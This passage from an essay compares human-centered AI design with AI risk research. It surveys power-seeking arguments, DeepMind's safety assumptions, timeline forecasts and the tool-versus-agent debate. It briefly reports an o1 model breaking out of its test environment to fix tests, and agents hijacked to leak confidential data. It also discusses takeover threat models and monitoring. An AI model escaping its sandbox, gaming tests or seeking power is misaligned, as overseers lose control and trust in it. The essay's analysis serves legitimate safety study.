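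Carlsmith considers the objection that people are intelligent planners and mostly don't try to take over the world. He answers that they rarely have an easy opportunity. Few people find it worthwhile to try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. Another objection is that developers won't select AI for seeking power the way evolution selected humans for it. Carlsmith takes this more seriously, because training might produce systems that plan well and never consider taking power. But he thinks this would be hard to arrange, because such a system would have to keep overlooking a useful means that it fully understood.

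Instrumental convergence is a prediction about how a capable agent would behave, so someone can accept every forecast about capability and still reject that prediction. Carlsmith calls it an empirical claim and one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

### Language models that don't maximize

Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI with the harmless-looking goal of making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it turns the solar system into equipment for counting them. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), an essay co-written by the legal scholar Peter Salib, objects that language models don't behave like this.

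The older arguments treated an AI's goals as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which would leave room for people. But language models learn by imitating human text, and their goals seem roughly human in conversation. They have also become excellent reasoners without becoming maximizers, which no one would have expected from the older arguments. The essay cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who found gaps in the argument that rationality alone leads to harmful behavior and concluded that instrumental convergence doesn't make catastrophe the default. Salib has separately argued that a rational AI might refuse to build a smarter successor because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. If he's right, two items on Bostrom's list (becoming smarter and keeping current goals) can conflict.

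The objection seriously weakens the random draw and the paperclip story. It weakens Carlsmith's argument much less, because he deliberately avoids describing agents as maximizers. His agents only have to notice, at least some of the time, that more access or money would help with what they are doing, as people constantly do without maximizing anything.

The essay also offers two replies to its own objection. The first is that training has changed. Developers build reasoning models by training ordinary language models to produce long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as those in mathematics. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies that people find alien. The essay suggests that goals learned by imitation could drift under this kind of training, though it bases this on the resemblance to AlphaZero,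 not on an experiment.

The second reply is that human-like goals wouldn't guarantee safety, since humans themselves fight wars over scarce resources. Salib and his co-author expect people and AI systems to compete for resources too, and propose giving sufficiently capable systems rights to hold property and make contracts, so that cooperation is worthwhile. This argument doesn't assume that AI systems are maximizers or even that they are severely misaligned, but it still assumes that they are capable agents with their own interests.

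### Google DeepMind's stated assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists its assumptions about the future, which research programs seldom do. The paper sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. Its example of a dangerous capability level is "Exceptional AGI", taken from Morris's *Levels of AGI* framework, which means a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

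AI risk researchers first assume that developers will keep using the *current paradigm*, in which systems become more capable through learning and search, using ever more computing power and data and better algorithms. They expect this because the paradigm has worked so far, these inputs can probably keep growing until about 2030, and no rival is mature. If progress stalled, much of the research would become irrelevant, but much of the danger would also go away. If a different paradigm took over, researchers would have to rethink their whole approach.

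They also assume *no human ceiling*, meaning that AI won't stop improving once it matches the best humans. Machines have already passed people at several tasks. The best chess program had an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of 3643 in 2024, against a human record of 2882, a gap that implies an expected score of nearly 99% for the program. AI systems are also becoming more general, and Shah and colleagues looked for a principled reason for progress to stop at the human level and found none. They admit that this last point is somewhat anecdotal.

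In 2025, a weakness in the case for general superhuman AI was that the clearly superhuman examples were specialists at chess, Go or protein structures. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives more varied examples, including AI work on a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Neither shows general superhuman ability, but both tasks are very different from board games.

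The no-ceiling assumption conflicts with HCAI's methods, which need people to be able to judge what their tools produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone trying to tell whether one of AlphaGo's moves is good. Their answer is *amplified oversight*, in which AI helps people supervise AI. Two copies of a model might each look for flaws in the other's work and explain them to a human judge, who could then penalise errors he would have missed alone. Shah and colleagues think this could work for systems moderately more capable than the overseer, though perhaps not for superintelligence.

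The next assumption is *uncertain timelines*. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that Exceptional AGI will arrive by 2030, but they don't predict a date because published forecasts vary widely and technological predictions have a poor record. For instance, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Shah and colleagues therefore focus on precautions that developers could apply to current systems at short notice.

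#### Acceleration

The fourth assumption is that AI could speed up its own development. Shah and colleagues again claim only that this is plausible, and use a growth model to show what it would take:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} I^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $I$ is the research effort that goes into improving it, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder progress gets as the software improves, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, $c$. Twice as efficient software then does twice as much research, so $I = cA$, and the equation becomes:

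$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta+1}$$

If $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, every doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, for example, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and growth explodes. With $\beta = 1.2$, each takes about 15% longer, and growth slows down.

The question is therefore whether the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is above or below 1, and nobody knows. Shah and colleagues report estimates by Erdil and colleagues, who found a ratio of 0.83 (standard error 0.15) for computer chess, where the data are best. In four other areas of software, the median estimate was above 1, but not significantly so in statistical terms. The model is also crude. It overstates growth by ignoring the computing power that experiments use up, and understates it by holding the number of computers fixed.

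#### Continuity

The last assumption is *approximate continuity*, the idea that general abilities won't make large sudden jumps as long as computing power, data and research effort grow gradually. It doesn't limit how fast abilities can grow in calendar time. If AI systems doing research multiplied the effort going into the field, abilities could leap within months and progress would still count as continuous.

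Shah and colleagues argue that large jumps are rare in any technology that many people are working hard to improve, because solving one problem usually leaves others that limit progress. They also cite evidence that scores on broad tests are fairly predictable. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power that went into the model. Performance on single tasks sometimes jumps, but rarely from chance to near-perfect in one step.

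Continuity allows the researchers to test their methods, find mistakes and revise, much as a human-centered design team does. It also lets them postpone problems that only far more capable systems would cause, and they explicitly leave new risks from superintelligence to later work. But they won't rely on learning from failures after release when an accident could do severe harm to humanity, whereas the team behind a clinic's booking assistant can wait to see what patients ask and then fix the assistant. This difference comes from both the size of the possible harm and expectations about capability.

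Some of DeepMind's precautions would look familiar to an HCAI designer, including telling users what a system is doing, checking with them before important or irreversible actions, and pausing when a user reacts badly. DeepMind adds defenses in case the system is working against its users, such as restricting its access and monitoring it like an untrusted employee.

### How widely the forecasts vary

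Risk researchers disagree a great deal about when advanced AI will arrive. Shah and colleagues collect several forecasts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra compared the computing power of the human brain with trends in machine learning. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, was 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040. Tom Davidson started from Cotra's estimates, allowed for growing investment in research, and got 2043. When he ignored how AI works and considered only how other ambitious technologies had fared, he gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036.

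Others expect it much sooner. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". They also quote Yoshua Bengio, who puts superhuman intelligence 5 to 20 years away with 95% confidence. Bengio's range is wide enough to support both urgent and fairly relaxed plans.

Genewein and colleagues explain how steady trends can produce such dramatic forecasts. They estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these multiply to roughly a tenfold yearly increase in *effective compute*, the amount of useful work that the world's AI hardware can do. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. They note that such extrapolations, including one by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and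 his colleagues, sound like science fiction.

But they don't treat the extrapolation as a prediction. They say that more computing power might bring only slow gains in ability, and that the current paradigm may reach its limits by the end of the decade. They also accept that AGI could turn out to be a "normal technology", about as disruptive as the internet or the smartphone. Their paper describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence (more scaling, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI) and lists the obstacles to each. Both the paper and DeepMind's safety plan are closer to contingency planning than to confident forecasting.

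### Risks that need no superhuman agent

Shah and colleagues sort risks by what drives them. In *misalignment*, the AI itself acts against its developer's intentions. In *misuse*, a person acts against those intentions by telling the system to cause harm, so the person can supply both the goals and the strategy. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges without having any aims of its own.

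Misuse requires dangerous abilities, but only in particular fields, and AI already has some of these abilities. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI might soon be capable of cyberattacks, and noted that a model had already found at least one new vulnerability in real software. A year later, Genewein and colleagues cited AI that had found and confirmed nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. Attackers could use the same skill, so even someone who expected AI progress to stop tomorrow would have reason to work on misuse.

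Gradual loss of human influence doesn't require a hostile agent either. Amadori and colleagues describe how people could hand over economic, political and social roles to AI one after another, until they have little say in what happens. Each decision could be sensible, with AI doing the job better or more cheaply. This scenario assumes little about agency, but it does assume AI general and cheap enough to replace people in most roles, which is a strong forecast about capability.

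Shah and colleagues class this as a *structural* risk, one that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behavior or one system's safety controls. They leave it out of their plan because addressing it mostly requires new norms and institutions. It is hard for HCAI to address too, because a designer can give the user full control of a product but can't stop the user's employer from deciding that it no longer needs a person in that role.

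### Which work depends on which forecast

| Line of work | What it expects of AI | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI from seizing power | Planning, strategic awareness, and superhuman skill at tasks that bring power | Full generality, maximization |
| Overseeing work that people can't judge | Better performance than the overseer's at the task in question | Hidden goals, much autonomy |
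| Preparing for runaway progress | AI that can do most AI research | A particular date |
| Preventing misuse | Dangerous skill in at least one field | Agency, generality |
| Preserving human influence | Enough range and low enough cost to replace people in most roles | Hostile goals, a sudden takeover |

No line of AI risk research, therefore, fully presupposes general, agentic and possibly superhuman systems. Research on power-seeking comes closest. It would lose most of its purpose if AI never became a strategically aware planner, while research on misuse would continue almost unchanged. HCAI researchers who doubt that such planners are coming have a reason to give power-seeking low priority, but no reason to neglect misuse.

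When powerful AI is expected to arrive matters more for choosing which AI risk research to do than for deciding whether to do any. Shah and colleagues favor precautions that fit current systems because powerful AI might come by 2030. They set aside basic research, such as mathematical theories of agents, which could make AI safer but may take many years to produce useful results. A risk researcher who expected Exceptional AGI in 2060 would have good reason to choose basic research.

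## Three meanings of calling AI a tool

HCAI researchers often call AI a tool, and a risk researcher may hear this as a prediction that AI will never plan and act for itself. Sometimes it is one. But people also use the word to express a preference about what to build, or a belief about what machines are. Premise 3, that the two fields' presuppositions are forecasts, fits only the prediction. The three claims are:

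- AI will remain a tool (a forecast);
- people should build AI as a tool (a design choice);
- AI can only ever be a tool, because machines have no intentions (a claim about its nature).

The forecast is about what people will build and use, so it would be wrong if they came to rely mainly on systems that act without asking. That reliance wouldn't show that the design choice was mistaken. Someone who wants developers to build tools would have reason to reconsider if tools served people worse than agents do, if they were no safer, or if nobody could build a useful one.

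What could count as evidence against the claim about nature depends on what "intention" means. If an intention is a mental state like a person's, a machine's behavior could not settle whether it has one. But if an intention is only whatever keeps a system working toward an outcome when conditions change, an experimenter can test for it by blocking the usual route to the outcome and seeing whether the system finds another.

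### "Just a tool (or a supertool)"

Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, an email to his Google Group dated 30 March, recounts a short correspondence about the word "tool" with Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information (and is not the Shah of DeepMind's safety plan). Before both spoke at a conference that month, Shneiderman wrote to Shah that people have agency, goals, intentions and desires, while "any computing machine is just a tool (or a supertool)." He blamed the term "agent" for making computers seem like people.

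Chirag Shah agreed about what AI is, but thought that "just a tool" might understate the practical stakes. He wrote that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know, weaken their motivation to learn and obscure who is accountable, because people deploy them as if they had agency. He liked the term "supertool" and wished he had used it himself.

Neither of them made a forecast in this exchange. They agreed about AI's nature and differed mildly about how much follows from it. Chirag Shah seems right that little follows. Shneiderman's email also reports a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* that month, in which flattering AI responses left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or repair a relationship. A system doesn't need intentions to have that effect. Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking depends on systems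 making plans and carrying them out, which doesn't obviously require intentions either, at least in the sense of mental states.

The correspondence soon turned to design. Shneiderman pointed out that ChatGPT has 25 built-in styles that most users don't know about. He proposed letting people start with a request in ordinary language and refine it on a panel showing the available goals, tones and formats. Chirag Shah suggested a competition to build a search interface that was useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window. The results could be evidence for or against a design, whatever the judges believed about machine intentions.

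### The debate of 1997

Shneiderman had debated much of this before. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from his two public debates with Maes that year. He defended *direct manipulation*, his 1982 name for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result within a tenth of a second, and can quickly undo their actions. One example, FilmFinder, showed 1,500 films as dots arranged by year and popularity, and users moved sliders to remove those that were too long or of the wrong kind.

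He also showed a display of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by how long they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Some unexpected lines looked like a bug but turned out to be drug arrests that police in one county had made on the same day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate every pattern that a person would notice.

Maes thought people had too much to do to look at everything themselves. The web was changing constantly, and many of its new users had little training. Her group's Kasbah system let people tell an agent to ask $12 for a used CD, accept as little as $9, and lower the price only when its two months were almost up. She answered the objection that a better interface would make agents unnecessary by saying that she wouldn't fix her own car even if it had a perfect interface for repairing the engine.

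The debaters agreed more than the title suggests. Maes said users must understand their agents and never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted that software could adapt itself out of sight, as a car engine does, if what the user sees stays predictable. Maes thought much of the remaining disagreement came from working on different problems. Shneiderman mostly designed for professionals with well-organised data, while she designed for casual users of a disorderly web, where a wrong recommendation did little harm.

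Shneiderman's central concern was that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents would obscure the responsibility of the programmers and operators who cause computer failures. Maes answered that people should take responsibility for agents acting on their behalf, as they should for other software. This part of the dispute was about norms, but Shneiderman also made claims that experiments could test, and he pressed the audience to measure learning time, errors and performance on realistic tasks. According to a press release from ACM (1997), the computing society behind one of the conferences, his side held that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. That claim is also testable, and Maes's car is a small counterexample.

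### A thermostat, an autopilot and a coding agent

A thermostat fits all three claims. Shneiderman lists it in his lecture slides as an active appliance. Its owner chooses the temperature and can override it, hardly anyone credits it with intentions, and nobody expects it to develop any. But it turns on the heating without anyone's approval, so something can act without approval and still be a tool in Shneiderman's sense.

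An autopilot is a better test of the design choice, because people disagree about how much control pilots should have. When a questioner brought up cockpits in 1997, Shneiderman said that people who can't predict what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off in an emergency, even when it could have helped. He therefore wanted simple, predictable systems and thorough training. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, says that human error now causes the overwhelming majority of airline accidents, and doubts that having a human pilot makes flying safer overall. Accident figures alone can't settle this, because they leave out the flights that pilots saved. A comparison of similar flights with and without human override could count against Shneiderman's choice, whether or not the autopilot has intentions.

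Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to speed up a payment page and goes to bed. For six hours it reads files, rewrites code, runs tests and tries something else whenever a test fails. This contradicts the forecast that AI will always wait for a person to approve each step, but it is consistent with the forecast that people will continue to set the goals, because the programmer set this one. The design choice depends partly on whether she can understand and undo the changes in the morning, and whether the agent could have deleted customer records overnight.

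The claim about nature doesn't help her with any of this. *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, a comment on LessWrong, asks what differs inside a machine between a tool ordered to reach a goal and an agent programmed with the same goal, and there may be no difference. The programmer could be right that her agent has no intentions and still be wrong to leave it running unsupervised overnight.

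### Karnofsky's tool AI

Risk researchers have their own version of this debate, which became prominent with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). In it, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why he wouldn't recommend the institute, which worked on making superhuman AI safe. One of his objections was that it had neglected the difference between tools and agents.

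His example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, ask for another or ignore it. An agent could do exactly the same calculation. The difference comes afterwards:

1. Both systems calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have.
2. The tool explains the result to a person. The agent carries out the action.

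Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate these steps in practically all modern software, so they could also build a highly general AI and leave out the instruction to act. He argued that such a system would have no reason to trick anyone. His definition is narrower than Shneiderman's, which also covers machines that act, such as dishwashers.

He made both a forecast and a recommendation, and the recommendation could hold even if the forecast was wrong. He thought tool AI should be the "default picture" of how general AI would work, because most software already ran that way, and he thought it would be much safer. He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He answered that the remedy in that case was security that stopped people from launching unsafe agents.

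Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, disputed both in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He answered the forecast by pointing out that most software doesn't make suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust the fuel mixture without first getting a person's approval. People overestimate how much software makes suggestions because they notice the software that does.

He had more serious doubts that the instruction to "just make suggestions" would make a tool safe. A tool that explains its plans has to choose an explanation, and its programmers have to give it a standard for choosing. If the standard is how happy the user will be, the best answer might persuade the user to take drugs. If the standard is accuracy, the tool needs a model of what the user believes and how each answer would change those beliefs, and searching for the most effective answer could again have unwanted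 results.

People might also be unable to check the suggestions. If the tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, a biologist who can't work out how the protein will fold has to trust the recommendation or test it. Testing would help with a drug, but much less with a plan that someone could try only once. Yudkowsky concluded that tool AI wasn't obviously the best idea, not that it was a bad one. He also concluded that building it safely would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

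Karnofsky's separation of the two steps still applies to language models, but it also makes a tool easy to convert into an agent. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes several levels of AI agent. Its sample code for a multi-step agent is a two-line loop that keeps carrying out the next step until the model's output ends the loop.

### The economic argument for agents

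Even if Karnofsky's tools worked as he hoped, people might not want them. Gwern's economic argument has roughly four premises.

1. People want results more than they want advice.
2. A person who must approve each action slows the system down, and this matters more as the AI gets faster.
3. As the AI improves, the person corrects fewer mistakes and eventually causes more than they correct.
4. Markets and armies penalise anyone who keeps the person in place.

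So people will prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse.

The premise that people want results is true of many tasks. As Gwern says, people want to be at their destination more than they want good advice about the route. The premise is less true of learning, or of activities people enjoy, such as driving through the mountains. This is why Shneiderman emphasises the satisfaction of having done something oneself.

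The premise about delay follows from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain when only part of it gets faster. If a person's part takes a fraction $h$ of the time and the AI's part becomes $k$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of:

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/k}$$

$S$ can't exceed $1/h$, however large $k$ becomes. Gwern gives the example of a trading program in which human oversight accounts for half the delay, so improving the program could at most double its speed. In a ten-hour job with nine hours of AI work and one hour of human review, dropping the review saves 10% of the time. If the AI work shrinks to one hour, dropping the review saves half the time, and if it shrinks to six minutes, about 91%.

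This is the strongest part of the argument, but it applies only when the process has to wait for the person. The supervisor in one of Shneiderman's control centers doesn't approve every action, and the programmer could review her agent's work once in the morning. Both arrangements keep some human control, but without the approval that made Karnofsky's tools seem safe.

Gwern's evidence for the premise about mistakes is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and people chose among its suggestions. By about 2007 human errors increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner. A person who overrules a hospital's scheduling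 program may know something about a patient that nobody entered in the records, or may care about something the program doesn't measure.

The premise about competition depends partly on who bears the losses from mistakes. Gwern finds the disaster at Knight Capital, a trading firm, unsurprising because such firms can't keep many people in the loop and so struggle to intervene before losses mount. A firm that bore all such losses might choose to trade more slowly. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

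Gwern also argues that agency makes an AI more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, when to run an experiment and how long to think will often learn more efficiently. He adds that an agent can always decline to act, so in principle it can do anything a tool can. But this shows only that an agent could match a tool's performance, and it leaves out the harm from unwanted actions. Gwern also defines "action" broadly. He counts paying attention to one part of an image as an action, and few people who want tool AI would object to that.

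Some writers doubt that developers could keep an AI in the role of a tool even if they wanted to. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a system asked for the best plan may notice that it is itself an especially useful resource for its user, so the best plan may involve using it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. It cites a test in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. One incident can't establish a trend, but if the trend is real, it counts against the design choice as well as the forecast, because intending to build a tool wouldn't be enough to produce one.

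### Drexler's bounded services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questioned the assumption, common in this debate, that general ability would belong to one system. It proposed thinking of advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services". Drexler was then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, a center for research on large-scale risks.

In Drexler's model, AI systems perform tasks, which he calls services, and people create these systems through research and development. Research and development is also a collection of tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he concludes that automated development of services "is general intelligence". A single mind that can do everything is unnecessary if there is a reliable way to produce whatever service someone needs next.

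Olivia Lee's *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (2021) describes a service as delivering bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, even if it is superintelligent at its own task. For example, if a health agency needed leaflets in a language that no program can translate, one service could collect texts in the language, another could train a translation program, and a third could test the result with native speakers. Each would stop when its job was done. Drexler doesn't rule out agents, but in a passage quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, he treats them as one class of product and denies that they are "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

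This is a good answer to the claim that general ability requires a general agent, but a weaker one to Gwern, because customers might still prefer agents among the services on offer. Someone also has to decide which services to request and how to combine them. If another program does this, the services may together amount to the kind of planning agent that Carlsmith described. Drexler's proposal probably works best for tasks with a natural end, such as translating a leaflet, rather than ongoing ones, such as running a company.

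His model also mixes a forecast with a recommendation, and he labels that part of the slides "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". If developers built general agents instead, his forecast would be wrong, but he could still think they had made a mistake.

### Who wants to build only tools

Yoshua Bengio takes the prospect of superhuman AI as seriously as almost anyone, and he wants to build something close to a tool. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) call it "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. A world model produces theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. The system is meant to understand the world and has no goals to pursue in it.

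Bengio and colleagues foresee three uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists, helping researchers build even more capable systems safely, and serving as a guardrail for agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit set by people. For example, the coding agent might propose deleting an old table of customer records, and the guardrail would block the deletion if the estimate was too high.

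The proposal addresses part of Yudkowsky's worry about explanations. Developers would train the system to find the most probable answer given the evidence, rather than to produce a desired effect on readers. Predictions can still have effects, since a published election forecast may change how people vote. The system could therefore predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make such a system safer, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computing power would bring the system closer to it. But this is a research plan, and nobody knows yet whether such a limited system could compete with agents.

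With the guardrail, Bengio and colleagues also plan for a world in which people build agents "in spite of the risks", so they aren't forecasting that AI will remain a tool. Anthony Aguirre made his own case for tool AI in 2025. He is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks.

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face make a similar recommendation but pay more attention to harms that present systems can cause. They rank systems by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, then chooses how to use particular functions, then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should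 develop systems at this level. The overnight coding agent writes and runs code, so whether it belongs there depends on how firmly its developers have restricted it.

They give several reasons. Errors can accumulate when one step depends on another. A system that gets 99% of steps right would complete a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time, if its errors were independent and it never corrected them. A criminal could also hijack an agent and tell it to send out confidential information. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI agents have genuine agency, because philosophers usually explain agency through mental states that nobody has shown AI to have. They say this doubt removes one possible benefit that might have offset the added risk.

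Support for tools therefore comes from HCAI, AI risk research and people outside both, but these supporters don't all want the same tools. Shneiderman would let tools act on their own in well-understood situations, whereas Bengio's would answer questions and leave action to others. A Scientist AI that did nearly all of a biologist's thinking might satisfy Bengio but disappoint Shneiderman, who wants people to learn and to feel that the achievement is theirs.

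### What capability progress can refute

In one small test of what happens when a forecast fails, Shneiderman changed his designs to suit the technology but kept his preference for user control. In 1997 he said that interfaces imitating a person were not the future of computing. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots that converse much as a person would. In 2026 he accepted that users might begin with a request in ordinary language, and added his control panel to it.

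Better AI can disprove forecasts that machines will be unable to do something, such as carry out long tasks without step-by-step direction. The forecast that AI will remain a tool also depends on what people choose, so a capable agent that nobody was willing to use would not disprove it.

Progress in AI would weaken the objection from accumulating errors, since a system that got 99.9% of steps right would complete the hundred-step task about 90% of the time. It would strengthen Bengio's objection, because he fears what a more capable agent could do with the wrong goals. But progress could also undermine the case for tools. Once people can't judge a system's advice, the tool's safety depends on whether its developers have made it honest. The design choice therefore relies on a forecast about either people's judgment or AI's honesty, though it isn't a forecast itself.

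If intentions are mental states, no benchmark could refute the claim that machines lack them. But someone who accepts this claim can still expect AI to be powerful, and can't infer from it that AI will be safe. Premise 3 is therefore only partly right about HCAI. It fits Shneiderman's doubts about machine intelligence, but not his remark to Chirag Shah or his preference for user control. Shneiderman doubts that machines will surpass human intelligence and Bengio expects them to, yet both would rather build tools than agents. Finding out which of them is right about capability wouldn't settle whether to build agents.

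## Language models and the assumption of bounded, known use

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without saying what it was for, and people soon used it to draft letters, fix programs and ask about rashes. The record since then is a fair test of what each field assumes. HCAI's methods need a team to know a system's users and tasks, or at least to learn them fast enough to keep up. Risk researchers expect AI to become more general and to improve quickly, and they have been right about both so far, as far as tests can measure. But a model's usefulness still depends heavily on where and how people use it.

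### From a specified task to a tested design

The team behind the clinic's booking assistant could turn each task on its list into requirements and write a test for each requirement. Without the list, nobody could tell whether the assistant had passed.

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task that its developer did not specify one by one, so the developer has no list of all its uses. The same training gives the model some ability to translate, write code and summarise contracts, and the user specifies the task by typing it. The developer can still test the model on thousands of questions, but has to choose them without knowing how closely they resemble what people will ask. A model that does very well on a medical exam may do worse when a frightened parent describes a child's symptoms out of order and leaves out the most important one.

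The developer also can't tell which errors matter. An invented detail is harmless in a bedtime story, but in a court filing it could make a lawyer lose the case. An overall error rate is therefore a poor measure of how safe the model is for any particular person.

A company that builds a product on the model can write its own list of tasks, as the clinic did when it limited its assistant to bookings. It may therefore still be able to derive tests from tasks, even though the model's developer and anyone offering the model as an open-ended chatbot cannot. But the company faces a new problem, because the developer may replace the model with a version the company has never tested.

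### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

European lawmakers ran into the same difficulty. In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks. The proposal classified systems as high-risk largely by their "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider has in mind, including its specific context and conditions. Providers of high-risk systems had to test them against measures suited to that purpose.

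This approach works well for a program that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the proposal's list of high-risk uses, so the provider would have to assess the risks to applicants, test the program's accuracy and tell employers how to supervise it. The provider would also have to consider foreseeable misuse, so the Commission didn't assume that customers would always follow instructions. But a chatbot's provider could say only that its purpose was to answer questions, and a recruiter could still paste in 200 CVs and ask for the best ten.

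EU member states began discussing provisions for general-purpose systems in late 2021, so ChatGPT can't have been the only reason for the change, though it made the issue much more urgent. The final law, adopted in 2024, keeps intended purpose as the basis for most high-risk rules and adds a chapter on general-purpose models. Developers must document these models and give information to companies that build on them. A company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties for that use.

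Lawmakers needed a criterion other than purpose for the most powerful models, and they chose the amount of computation used in training. They presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Its developer then has to evaluate it, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and report serious incidents. Training computation is a crude proxy for capability, but a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what the model is for.

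The Act therefore relies on a system's purpose when the provider can state one, and on its capability when nobody can. This is evidence against the idea that design for known uses could cover all of AI, but not against using such methods for the program that ranks applicants.

### Uses that developers learn after release

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer has records of what people ask. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages from consumer accounts without anyone reading them. By July 2025, about 700 million people were sending some 18 billion messages a week. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, and programming for only about 4% of messages. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in a year.

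People used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a different mix of tasks. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched more than four million Claude conversations to a US government database of occupational tasks. Software development and writing made up nearly half of the use. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the occupation's tasks. In 57% of cases people seemed to be working with Claude, for example by learning from it or revising a draft together, and in the rest they handed it the task.

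These studies only partly support the assumption that AI is becoming general, because generality, as defined earlier, depends on reaching some chosen threshold. They show that people use one model for many kinds of work, but not that its answers meet a professional standard.

The results are mixed for HCAI. No team could have listed these uses in advance, but it can learn the common ones quickly, and a few categories cover most of them. Rare uses are harder to learn about, and some, such as asking for help with a weapon, matter more than the common ones. At 18 billion messages a week, a use that accounts for one message in a million still comes up 18,000 times.

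Chat records also leave out much of the context of use. A record can show a question about a drug dose but not whether a nurse or a parent asked it, or what they did with the answer. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people can run it on their own computers, and the developer sees none of their requests.

Some contexts are therefore unknown before release but easy to learn about within days. Discovering others takes interviews and field studies, which HCAI researchers know how to do. A few may be discovered only through an accident, and risk researchers worry most about these.

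### How METR computes a task horizon

The best-known measure of the speed of progress is METR's task horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time.
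2. It gives an AI agent the same tasks, with six runs at each.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
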